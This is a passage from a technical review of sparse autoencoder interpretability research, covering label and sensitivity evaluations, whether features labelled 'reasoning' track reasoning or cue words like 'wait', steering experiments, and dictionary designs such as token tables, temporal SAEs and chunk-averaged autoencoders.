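- For the word feature, about 40 of the activating passages are about biology, so the judge gets those right and the other 10 wrong. It also gets the 50 random passages right, for a score of 90%.
- For the biology feature, it gets all 100 right.

Both scores look good. Now suppose that all 100 passages contain " cell", half of them about biology and half with other meanings:

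| Feature | Right on 50 biological uses | Right on 50 other uses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of the word | 45 | 5 | 50% |
| Biological uses only | 45 | 50 | 95% |

The label for the word feature now scores no better than a coin toss. The label "the word 'cell'" would score 90% on the same passages, but so would a judge who always answered "active". Testing that label properly would also require passages without the word. Researchers have run a related test on features labelled "reasoning", adding the tokens that most strongly activate each feature to unrelated text.

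Strong activations also tend to be easier to interpret than weak ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this without labels by asking people or language models to pick the one passage in five that doesn't activate a feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For 56 features from a model with 135 million parameters, people were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the four passages came from the feature's strongest activations. A label based only on those passages may therefore describe the feature where it is easiest to interpret.

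This method avoids errors from a bad label, but it still favours token features. The active tokens in the passages were highlighted, so a person who sees "market" highlighted four times can find the odd one out without reading the context. The test would be much more informative if the fifth passage used the same word in another sense.

### Features that miss similar text

The " cell" feature misses 10% of the word's uses, and this too could go unnoticed in a set of random passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured such failures directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked for ten new ones like them. Sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate the feature. The method uses no label, so a bad label can't lower the result.

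The study examined 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9 in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. Most high-scoring features were thus fairly reliable, but the score didn't identify the exceptions. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, as one would expect if absorption creates more gaps there.

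The failures don't seem to come from badly written passages. People rated 79% of a sample of passages that had failed to activate their features as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

High sensitivity still doesn't show that a feature represents a concept. If all the examples contain "watermelon", the new passages probably will too, and a feature for that word will be active on them. Tian and colleagues also left out features that were often inactive after they shortened each example to ten tokens on either side of the active one. This rule and another against rare features removed 79% of the features in the widest dictionaries. The remaining sample probably contains too many features that depend on a word and too few that depend on a long passage.

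### Labels that are wrong in other ways

Some labels describe a topic when the feature is much narrower. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as instructions for web development. Text generated from that label didn't activate the feature, but text about the programming language Dart, with terms such as "package:flutter", activated it strongly. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", and text written to match that label didn't activate it either.

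In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found more cases of bad labels when they tested how well single features from Gemma-2-9B could classify examples in 113 two-class datasets. One feature identified Italian items almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". This feature seems closer to a general concept than its label suggests, so bad labels don't always make features look more abstract than they are.

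The label "mentions of living rooms" is too broad. The feature detected the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. They then tried the phrase on its own in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. An explanation score based on English passages wouldn't have revealed this difference.

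A feature can also do well at a task for a reason unrelated to its apparent subject. One feature, active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, distinguished text written by ChatGPT from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. That score could be mistaken for evidence that the feature represents an AI writing style. Kantamneni and colleagues used the feature's activation at the last token of each text, and in this dataset the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. An ordinary classifier trained on the model's activations learned the same shortcut.

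## Do features labelled "reasoning" track reasoning or its words?

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working before they answer, and this text is full of words like "wait", "but" and "therefore". Several studies have found dictionary features that are more active on such text than on other text, and have labelled them reasoning features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether these features respond to the reasoning or only to its typical words. Inserting a few words into ordinary text raised the activation of most of them, and none of the others they examined passed a second test. Other experiments suggest that some features do influence how a model reasons, so the dispute is partly about what a feature must do to count as a reasoning feature.

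### How earlier studies chose the features

Most studies identify "reasoning" features by contrastive selection. Researchers run the model on text with reasoning and text without it, then keep the features whose activation differs most between the two. If "wait" is common in the reasoning text and rare in the other text, a feature that activates only on "wait" will rank near the top. The word is a token-level confound, because it accompanies reasoning and could by itself explain the difference.

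Some methods use the words themselves to select features. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) chose ten words that DeepSeek-R1 uses more often in its reasoning traces than people do in reference solutions. They scored each of 65,536 features by its activity from two tokens before those words to three tokens after, then inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts with features that raise the logits of keywords for a reasoning strategy. Features found this way might still represent reasoning, but their link to the words can't count as evidence, because the researchers selected for it.

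Comparing good reasoning with bad reasoning has a similar problem. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a dictionary on solutions that had earned a high or low reward during a model's training. Some features separated the two groups well, but 99% of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only the box, the length and whether the working had ended reached an AUROC of 0.70, and one that used the text's words reached 0.75 on new examples. The features may therefore mostly indicate that a solution is complete.

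### Inserting the words without the reasoning

Ma and colleagues ran their tests in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a method of ranking features. The six models have 2 to 12 billion parameters. One set of reasoning texts contains worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and the other has reasoned answers to questions on many subjects. The comparison texts were ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. They cut all texts into passages of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, so a single occurrence of the word "wait" was enough to give a passage a high value.

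In 20 of the configurations, they ranked features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

- d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / standard deviation within the groups

If a feature averages 6 on reasoning text and 4 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, then d = 0.8. The list for each configuration contained the top 100 features, or fewer if not enough qualified. In the Gemma 3 models, the two sets of reasoning texts produced lists that shared only 11 to 32 features. This suggests that the method picks up the style of a particular set as well as anything common to reasoning.

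For each candidate, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active. They then inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary passages, for example by putting three tokens at the start, and compared the activations with those on 500 passages without insertions. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by the one with the largest effect, again measured by Cohen's d. Adding up their results for the 14 main configurations gives:

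| Effect of inserting tokens | Their term | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | Token-driven | 614 (44%) |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Partially token-driven | 167 (12%) |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Weakly token-driven | 255 (18%) |
| Negligible (below 0.2, or not significant) | Context-dependent | 364 (26%) |

The first three groups together make up 45% to 90% of the candidates in each main configuration, which is the study's headline result. Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43% to 96%.

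The headline range includes small effects, which are weak evidence that a feature follows tokens. If d = 0.2 and activations follow bell-shaped distributions, a random passage with insertions would activate the feature more than a random unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the main configurations, 29% to 75% of candidates show medium or large effects. The two Gemma 2 models show large effects for at most 8% of candidates. With 500 passages per group, chance would rarely produce even a small effect. However, any insertion disrupts a passage, so passages with random tokens inserted would be a better comparison than unaltered ones.

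Even when a feature responds to inserted tokens, those tokens may not explain all of its activity. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, Ma and colleagues report that insertion raises the median activation from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 on real reasoning text. The average rises from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate that average.

### Counterexamples for the remaining features

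A feature that ignores isolated words might still respond to a style of writing. In the second stage, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro their top tokens and strongest examples. Gemini proposed what each feature might detect, then wrote two kinds of test:

- **Text without reasoning** that fits the proposed pattern. It counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning examples.
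- **Paraphrases of the reasoning** that keep the meaning but change the wording. They counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini could revise its guess and try again for up to ten rounds, with five new texts of each kind per round. It stopped early once it had three successful counterexamples of each kind. In its final verdicts, it classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations, and none of the 126 from the other eight, as genuine reasoning features.

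One feature is active on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It also responds to a passage about coring an apple, which contains no reasoning in the usual sense. Another feature responds to words for handling things one at a time, such as "separately" and "individually", including in instructions for packing china. Both had looked like features for step-by-step reasoning because the original texts use these phrases when breaking a problem into parts.

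### Why a sparsity penalty may favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. They assume that an activation during reasoning combines a cue, such as "wait", which always has the same direction, with a second part that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next and spreads evenly over many directions. Even if the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, the best solution under the sparsity penalty λ reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than λ/2 to zero.

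Suppose that both parts have a size of 1 and that λ = 0.5, so every strength shrinks by 0.25. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75, or 56% of its squared size. If the varied part spreads over 100 directions, its typical strength in each is only 1/√100 = 0.1, so almost all of it disappears:

| Directions in the varied part | Typical strength in each | Share of squared size kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% |
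| 25 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

The theorem states that, for a fixed penalty, the share kept falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. A second theorem gives a similar limit for TopK dictionaries. Unlike feature absorption, this effect doesn't require a specific feature to take over the role of a general one.

The theorem's main weakness is that it treats everything except the cue as random variation. Real reasoning contains recurring steps, such as checking a result or recalling a formula. If the language model represents each of these steps in its own direction, the dictionary could keep those directions despite the penalty, as it does the cue. Ma and colleagues present their theoretical model as motivation for their experiments, and it shows why a dictionary could miss reasoning but doesn't establish that real dictionaries do.

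### Whether the definition is too strict

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature as one that is much more active on reasoning than on other text, doesn't respond to typical reasoning phrases in other text, and remains stable when a paraphrase preserves the logic. These conditions are reasonable for a feature labelled simply "reasoning". A monitor based on a feature that fails them would miss reasoning in an unfamiliar style and raise false alarms on text that merely uses reasoning phrases, such as recipes.

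But some of the counterexamples are disputable. One supposedly non-reasoning passage describes a person who needs to check a car's tyre pressures, finds the recommended pressure on the door label and works out which tyre looks low. Many people would call that practical reasoning. A paraphrase for the same feature turns a first-person account of sharing 17 sweets between two children into an impersonal report of the division. A feature for the arithmetic should stay active, but a feature for planning one's next step could reasonably turn off. Such a feature might be accurately labelled "first-person planning", and it would track more than a single word.

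The procedure also gives a feature many chances to fail. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind, and the search ended after three successes of each, so even a feature that behaves correctly on 90% of difficult cases would be likely to fail. Tests of explanation scores and sensitivity have shown that most features with good labels have some gaps. Running the same procedure on features with a clear meaning, such as one for Arabic script, would show how often it rejects a good feature. Having a second model or a person judge the results would also help, since Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdict.

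### What steering can show

Earlier authors rely heavily on steering to argue that their features matter. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) made two DeepSeek models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more often, and also less often, by adding or subtracting directions. Galichin and colleagues amplified individual features and measured accuracy on three benchmarks. The table shows two of their features on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

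| Steering | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12,400 |
| Feature 16778 | 56.7% | 14,100 |
| Feature 61104 | 66.7% | 12,000 |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, is less impressive than it looks because it corresponds to only four of the benchmark's 30 problems. Galichin and colleagues also chose most of the features for this test because those features had done best among the 46 on another of the three benchmarks. Only nine of the 46 had improved accuracy on that benchmark by at least half a point.

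Ma and colleagues object that steering a "wait" feature could have such effects even if the feature represents only the word. The model would write "wait" more often, and then reconsider its answer because reconsideration usually follows that word in its training data. Their own steering test is less useful, because the steering probably damaged the model's ability to give an answer at all. Amplifying three top-ranked features in Gemma-3-12B lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The paper's summary calls the changes minimal, but 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

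Experiments on the word "wait" partly support the objection. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for features that make "wait" more or less likely just before a model writes it. They used a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two related models. Amplifying many of the features that promote the word just produced "WaitWait". Amplifying others, including some that make "wait" less likely, led the model to start again, recall loosely related facts or finish its answer. On 100 mathematics problems, steering each of four selected features lengthened the answers by 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed within three points of the original 81% for three of them and fell to 61% for the fourth, so longer and more hesitant text is poor evidence of better reasoning.

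Other results are harder to explain by words alone. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took a direction from a model before it was finetuned to write long reasoning, and added it to the finetuned version. This made the finetuned model backtrack more, although the direction doesn't directly raise the logits of backtracking words. Directions from later layers do raise those logits, but were less effective at causing backtracking. These were ordinary steering directions, not dictionary features, but they show that a model can contain a direction that causes backtracking without directly promoting the words associated with it.

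Galichin and colleagues also looked for counterparts of their 46 features in dictionaries trained on the model as it was before reasoning training. They found none at first, and only 4% after training the dictionary further on reasoning text. When they used both the reasoning model and reasoning text, they found 51% to 60%. A feature that only identified a word should have appeared once the dictionary was trained on enough text containing that word. The features therefore seem to depend on something the model learned during reasoning training, though that could be a new way of representing the word.

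### What a cue word can reveal

A feature linked to a cue word may still play a role in reasoning, because the word itself may depend on the model's judgement of its answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" follows at least half of the answers that models propose in the middle of their working, but only about 2% or fewer of their final ones. Adding a direction associated with confidence changed how likely these words were.

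It therefore matters whether a feature is active before "wait", when it may reflect doubt about the answer and help cause the word, or on "wait", when it may only record what the model has just read. Ma and colleagues' insertions can identify features that respond to the word, but they can't show whether those features also carry information about doubt when the model generates the word on its own.

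Strong steering can't show what a feature normally does. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a published feature that is active when Gemma 2 2B doesn't recognize a name. Amplifying the feature far beyond its usual range makes the model decline to answer, but setting it to naturally occurring values hardly changes the model's behaviour. They recommend copying a feature's value from an input that produces a behaviour into a similar input that doesn't, and the reverse. For reasoning, this would mean copying a feature's value from a point where the model backtracks to one where it continues.

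### A feature that starts the reasoning

The earlier authors don't appear to have published a reply to Ma and colleagues. The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't discuss Ma and colleagues' study. He, Xiong and colleagues also used contrastive selection, but they compared prompts that ask for step-by-step working with prompts that ask for a direct answer, and measured features mainly at the first step of the answer. They then kept features that improved accuracy when amplified on training questions.

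Amplifying one feature at that first step raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 24.5% to 73.3%. Asking for step-by-step working gave 79.3%, but the answers were almost three times as long. To test whether the feature follows words, He and colleagues asked the model to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without doing any calculations. The feature was less active then than when they asked for a direct answer.

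This result suggests that the feature doesn't simply track words, but it might represent a decision to write a worked solution rather than a short answer. Writing out the solution can greatly improve accuracy because the model can then use intermediate results from its own text. He and colleagues describe the feature as a signal for a reasoning mode, since higher activation doesn't reliably improve answers.

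They also suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B while it worked step by step:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.1% | 12.1% | 421 | 479 |
| Logic puzzles | 98.8% | 62.8% | 458 | 401 |
| GPQA | 18.8% | 21.7% | 510 | 476 |

The model still wrote long answers, but far fewer were correct on the first two tests. On GSM8K, this may be because many of the longer answers were cut off before they reached a result. The original GPQA answers average 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests a limit of about 512, and the same limit may have applied to GSM8K. The logic puzzles are better evidence because those answers became shorter. Suppressing 25 random features equally strongly would show whether the loss is specific to these features.

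### Reasoning spread over many features

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass their test alone. Even much simpler abilities can involve many features. To test how a model with 70 million parameters matches verbs to singular or plural subjects, Che and Li used a set of 147 features from earlier work. Copying the values of all 147 reproduced much of the behaviour. It would be surprising if reasoning in a much larger model depended on a single feature.

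*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) also describes reasoning as the result of many features acting together. Suppressing the most active features in a DeepSeek model made its continuations longer but less informative, and disrupted the formatting of its solutions. That fits this description, but suppressing very active features could disturb almost any ability.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for larger units instead. They averaged the activations over each sentence of a model's working and trained dictionaries with only 5 to 50 features, so each feature had to cover a broad type of sentence. When they retrained a 15-feature dictionary from different random starting values, 93% of the features reappeared on average.

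They then used these sentence types to guide a base model, the version before reasoning training. Wherever its next-token prediction differed from the reasoning model's, they identified the type most active in the reasoning model and added a matching direction to the base model. This recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy on mathematics problems for models that had learned to reason through trial and reward, but only 11% for those trained on another model's written solutions.

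Averaging over a sentence reduces the influence of any one token, but a sentence's type could still depend on its opening word. Venhoff and colleagues also trained the added directions to reproduce the reasoning model's next token, so some directions might work by making the base model write "Wait", after which it continues on its own. The paraphrase test could help here too. If the feature for checking a result stays active on sentences that do this in unfamiliar words, it tracks more than the usual phrases.

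## Can dictionaries be trained to look past single tokens?

An ordinary dictionary uses many features for single tokens because common tokens dominate the error that training reduces. Researchers have tried three changes to make features less likely to track single tokens. The first stores a vector for every token in a table outside the dictionary. The second rewards some features for staying active from one token to the next, and the third trains on averages over whole passages. Each produces more features for topics or longer patterns. Their drawbacks differ because the first moves information about tokens into the table, the second moves it into a separate group of features, and the third removes it from the training data.

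### A table of token vectors

Dooms and Wilhelm left the encoder as it was and gave the decoder one more term:

- Decoder: x̂ = Dh + c + T(t)

Here t is the current token, and T(t) is its row in a lookup table that covers the whole vocabulary. Each row starts as half of the model's activation on that token alone, and training then adjusts the row.

In the earlier toy case, the activation was (2, 0.6, 0.8). Feature 1 stood for " dog" and feature 3 for stories about animals. If the table's row for " dog" is (2, 0, 0), the table replaces feature 1's part of the reconstruction. Feature 3 and the table together give (2, 0.57, 0.76), and the loss falls from 0.295 to 0.0975. Feature 1 can then represent something else.

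Dooms and Wilhelm tested the idea on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with dictionaries of 12,288 features. With the table, an autoencoder needed about 25% fewer active features than an ordinary one to reach the same reconstruction quality. It also matched the ordinary autoencoder's final scores after a sixth to a tenth of the training. The improvement held in every layer from 5 to 11.

Fewer than 5% of the features responded strongly to any token on its own. That test is easy to pass, because the table starts from the activations of lone tokens. In a second test, on ordinary text, Dooms and Wilhelm took each feature's strongest example and measured how many of the final tokens it took to reach 90% of the full activation. With the table, fewer features needed only the last token and more needed at least three.

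Most of these features are still far from abstract. Dooms and Wilhelm describe about 25 features from one dictionary, and only one of them responds to the theme of a passage (film plots). Many of the others respond to parts of words or to word pairs such as "found that" and "shown that".

They also rated 20 features from each of five dictionaries without knowing which dictionary each came from. Complexity runs from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, and consistency from 1 for no pattern to 5 for no exceptions:

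| Dictionary | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Dooms and Wilhelm call these ratings preliminary because the samples are small. RES-JB has no table, but its ratings are closer to those of the two dictionaries with tables than to those of the other two, so other differences in training may matter about as much as the table.

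A smaller test used Pythia-1.4B. Replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction makes its predictions worse, and the table reduced this damage:

| Layer | Increase in loss, TopK | Increase in loss, TopK with table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The relative gain shrinks from 41% in layer 12 to 22% in layer 20. These dictionaries trained on only 70 million tokens, which favours the design that learns faster. However, Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign of the ordinary version catching up.

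The table adds 3% to 5% to the training time and roughly doubles the memory for common dictionary sizes. But the extra memory grows with the vocabulary. GPT-2's table holds 38.6 million numbers. Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 tokens and activations of 2,304 numbers, so its table would hold 590 million, about eight times as many as a dictionary with 16,384 features holds. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest storing rows for only the most common tokens if memory is limited.

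The table also depends on where the tokenizer splits words. At the end of "northeastern", it supplies a vector for "astern", even if the model by then represents the whole word instead of that fragment. Training can shrink this vector, or the features can correct for it, but the table supplies the same vector for every "astern".

### Features that stay active across neighbouring tokens

The topic of a text usually lasts for many tokens, while the part of speech changes from word to word. Temporal SAEs, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use this difference. They assign the first 20% of the features to a "high-level" group and the rest to a "low-level" group. As in a Matryoshka dictionary, the first group has to rebuild the activation on its own, and both groups together have to rebuild it more accurately. The new part is a contrastive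 term:

- Loss = error of the high-level group + error of all features + α × contrastive term
- Contrastive term = −log [exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)]

Here zᵢ lists the strengths of the high-level features at a token in text i, and zᵢ′ lists them at the token before. The function s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all the texts in a training batch. (The full version adds a second term with the two tokens swapped.)

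Suppose a batch contains two texts. If the high-level features at a token have a similarity of 0.9 with those at the previous token and 0.1 with those in the other text, the term is 0.37. If the features follow individual words and both similarities are 0.1, the term is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if the features never change, because both similarities are then 1, so the autoencoder can't lower the term just by keeping the same features on everywhere.

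Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal SAEs with about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma, the temporal SAE and a Matryoshka dictionary each explained 75% of the variance, and BatchTopK explained 76%. All three had an average explanation score of 0.83. Probes trained on the temporal SAE's features were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech.

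The balance depends on the training settings. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token in Pythia-160M with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour, probes identified the question 11 percentage points more often but the part of speech 10 points less often. Giving half of the features to the high-level group had a similar effect.

Even the high-level group contains features that seem to follow spelling. One has the automated label "words related to Colorado or colon", two words that share little besides their first four letters. Absorption was also slightly higher than in the Matryoshka dictionary (0.24 against 0.22), so smoother features don't remove the gaps at particular tokens.

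A later replication had mixed results. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained temporal SAEs on the same layers of the same two models. They used a measure from Bhalla and colleagues based on how sharply features change between neighbouring tokens, where lower is smoother:

| Model | Study | High-level group | Low-level group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
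| Pythia-160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The Gemma results agree exactly, but the order is reversed in Pythia. Luo and colleagues also found that the two groups' signals fade at similar rates after a feature activates, so assigning a feature to the high-level group doesn't guarantee that it will track anything lasting.

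The main cost is memory. Every training example needs the previous token's activation as well, so batches have to be smaller.

### Averages over a passage

The third approach changes the autoencoder's input to an average over the tokens in a passage. In a 32-token passage, a direction present at only one token with a strength of 1 has a strength of about 0.03 in the average, while a topic present throughout with a strength of 0.3 keeps that strength. Averaging therefore weakens most token information before training starts, though a word that occurs in every sentence is weakened less than one that occurs once.

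Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) applied this to chatbot conversations in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, with one average for each user or assistant turn. The activations came from Qwen-2.5-7B as it read a large collection of existing conversations. In one, a chatbot had given 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged dictionary had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the most active features of an ordinary dictionary concerned only digits and calculation.

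In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to ordinary text in *Beyond Token Scale*. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and had the model process each chunk separately. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of two neighbouring chunks and f is the whole autoencoder, the main designs differ only in their target:

- Mean-Chunk: ‖f(μ_A) − μ_A‖²
- Cross-Chunk: ‖f(μ_A) − μ_B‖², and the same with A and B swapped

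Recording repeated words and formatting still helps Mean-Chunk lower its training loss, because they are part of the average it reconstructs. It helps Cross-Chunk only if those details also help predict the neighbouring passage. A third design, Joint-Chunk, predicts both averages but uses only the first half of its features for the neighbour.

Each of these dictionaries has 65,536 features, with about 128 active at a time, and was trained on activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. The training text contained a billion tokens, but averaging reduced these to about five million examples.

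The larger cost is the loss of detail. Der and colleagues measured reconstruction error relative to the size of the activation, so that always answering zero would score 1:

| Dictionary | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged dictionary does worse on single tokens than no reconstruction. The nested version compromises by training half of its features to rebuild the turn average and all of them together to rebuild each token. It loses little accuracy on either task, but its features describe whole turns much less completely than those of the turn-averaged dictionary.

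### How the chunk-level study compared the methods

Wang and colleagues trained their own temporal SAE and an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary on the same text. The table gives their main results, with the better-scoring chunk design in the last column:

| Test | BatchTopK | Temporal | Chunk-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features judged to represent a concept | 17.2% | 16.8% | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |
| Related passage found among the top five | below 64.1% | 64.1% | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) |
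| Backtracking detected without cue words | under 5% | under 5% | 66% (Mean-Chunk) |

For the first test, a language model read ten passages that strongly activated a feature. The feature passed if at least six of the passages shared a meaning that no simple rule about words or formatting could explain. Mean-Chunk doubled the share that passed, but almost two thirds of its features still failed.

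In the retrieval test, the autoencoders had to find another chunk of the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks shared at most a tenth of their vocabulary, so matching words helped little. Cross-Chunk's lead fits its training, which rewards predicting a neighbouring chunk.

The reasoning test responds to Ma and colleagues' finding that "reasoning" features often follow words such as "wait". Wang and colleagues chose one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. They then used one set of passages rewritten to keep the reasoning but remove the usual words, and a second set rewritten to keep the words but remove the reasoning. Temporal did best on the original passages but scored 25.9% on the rewritten ones, averaging detection in the first set and rejection in the second. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk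 scored 59% to 64%.

A feature that never activated would score 50% on this average, since it would reject everything it should but detect nothing. Both token-level dictionaries scored lower than that on these passages. Encouraging features to stay active across neighbouring tokens evidently didn't stop them from depending on cue words.

However, the test was unusually hard for the token-level dictionaries. Wang and colleagues built the misleading passages around words that activate the BatchTopK and Temporal features, and removed such words from the passages with genuine reasoning. They did not build a matching set from phrases that activate the chunk-level features. A fairer test would look for counterexamples to every dictionary's features, as Ma and colleagues did.

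The results also depend on how a document is scored. A token-level feature counted as active if any single token exceeded its threshold, so it had many chances for a false alarm. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged BatchTopK's features over chunks of 128 tokens, the features rejected 24 percentage points more of the misleading backtracking passages but detected 31 points fewer of the original ones. Temporal's results changed by at most five points.

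Their explanation scores are also biased, because the labelling model was instructed to describe the whole passage and not to search for a trigger token. A feature for "wait" could therefore get only a vague or wrong label, even though the correct one would be easy to write.

Finally, their temporal SAE, unlike the original, divides the similarities in the contrastive term by 0.1, which makes the differences between them ten times as large. The comparison may therefore understate what a well-tuned temporal SAE can do.

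### The preference built into each design

All three designs reflect a view of which features are worth finding. Luo and colleagues object that choosing in advance which features should carry lasting information introduces "experimenter bias". If researchers reward features for resembling topics, finding topic features is weaker evidence that the model itself organizes text by topic.

*Priors in Time* (2025) argues in reply that ordinary autoencoders also make an assumption, because they treat tokens as independent of one another. An ordinary dictionary is therefore not a neutral baseline. In the paper's experiments, activations depended strongly on recent context, so the independence assumption fits language models poorly.

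A new dictionary design may still hide something the model uses. Cho and colleagues found that, in most layers, removing a single-token feature lowers the logit of that feature's token. Models also need to know the current token to complete words split across tokens. A dictionary without token features would leave these parts of the computation unexplained.

The lookup table keeps the information but makes it hard to separate into individual properties. The row for " lion" can include that the word is a noun, names an animal and begins with L, all in one vector that doesn't count toward sparsity. Any property that is fixed for a token could move from the features into the table, which would be an extreme form of feature absorption. The first-letter test would be a good way to check for this, but Dooms and Wilhelm didn't run it. A temporal SAE has less of this problem, because its low-level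 features can still represent tokens one property at a time. A chunk-level dictionary, by contrast, loses information through averaging and can't recover it.

Luo and colleagues propose letting each feature learn how long it should last. In their persistent SAE, the decoder uses a running value h instead of the current activation a:

- hₜ = λ × hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) × aₜ

If λ is 0.1, 10% of a feature's value remains after one token without new activation. If λ is 0.99, 37% remains after 100 such tokens. Training raises λ for a feature if its past activity helps reconstruct later activations. Most features ended up with short memories and a few with long ones, although nobody had assigned them to these groups.

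This removes one choice by the researcher, but it also means a feature can stay active after the model has lost the signal. That can't happen in a temporal SAE, which computes its features from the current activation alone. A persistent SAE has its own memory. At the highest permitted λ, 0.999, it would still hold 70% of a feature's value after 350 tokens, even if the model had discarded the information at once. The running values also include 400 to 500 active features per token, instead of about 20.

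### When to keep token features

Token features are worth keeping when the exact text matters. A researcher who studies spelling needs to know which token the model received and which letters the model has learned to associate with that token. Exact tokens also matter in code, where one closing bracket can change what a program does. Bhalla and colleagues give this example, along with vowel sounds in poetry. An average over a passage doesn't record which token came where, so it is a poor starting point for explaining how a model copies a name or a number.

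Der and colleagues measured this trade-off. They gave a language model a list of a turn's active features and asked it to pick the matching text from ten candidates. It was right 95.0% of the time with per-token features and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. In direct comparisons of which list described the turn more completely, the turn-averaged features beat the same per-token features 79.7% of the time. The second result depends partly on the judge. One model chose almost at random when the researchers supplied the beginning of its answer, though the other three setups all favoured turn-averaged features.

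Designs that look past tokens are therefore better suited to sorting documents by subject, finding related passages in different words, or summarizing a long conversation. They can also reduce the number of features to analyze. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, Der and colleagues estimate that tracing how features influence one another across four layers would involve about 5,000 turn-averaged features, compared with about 128,000 per-token features.

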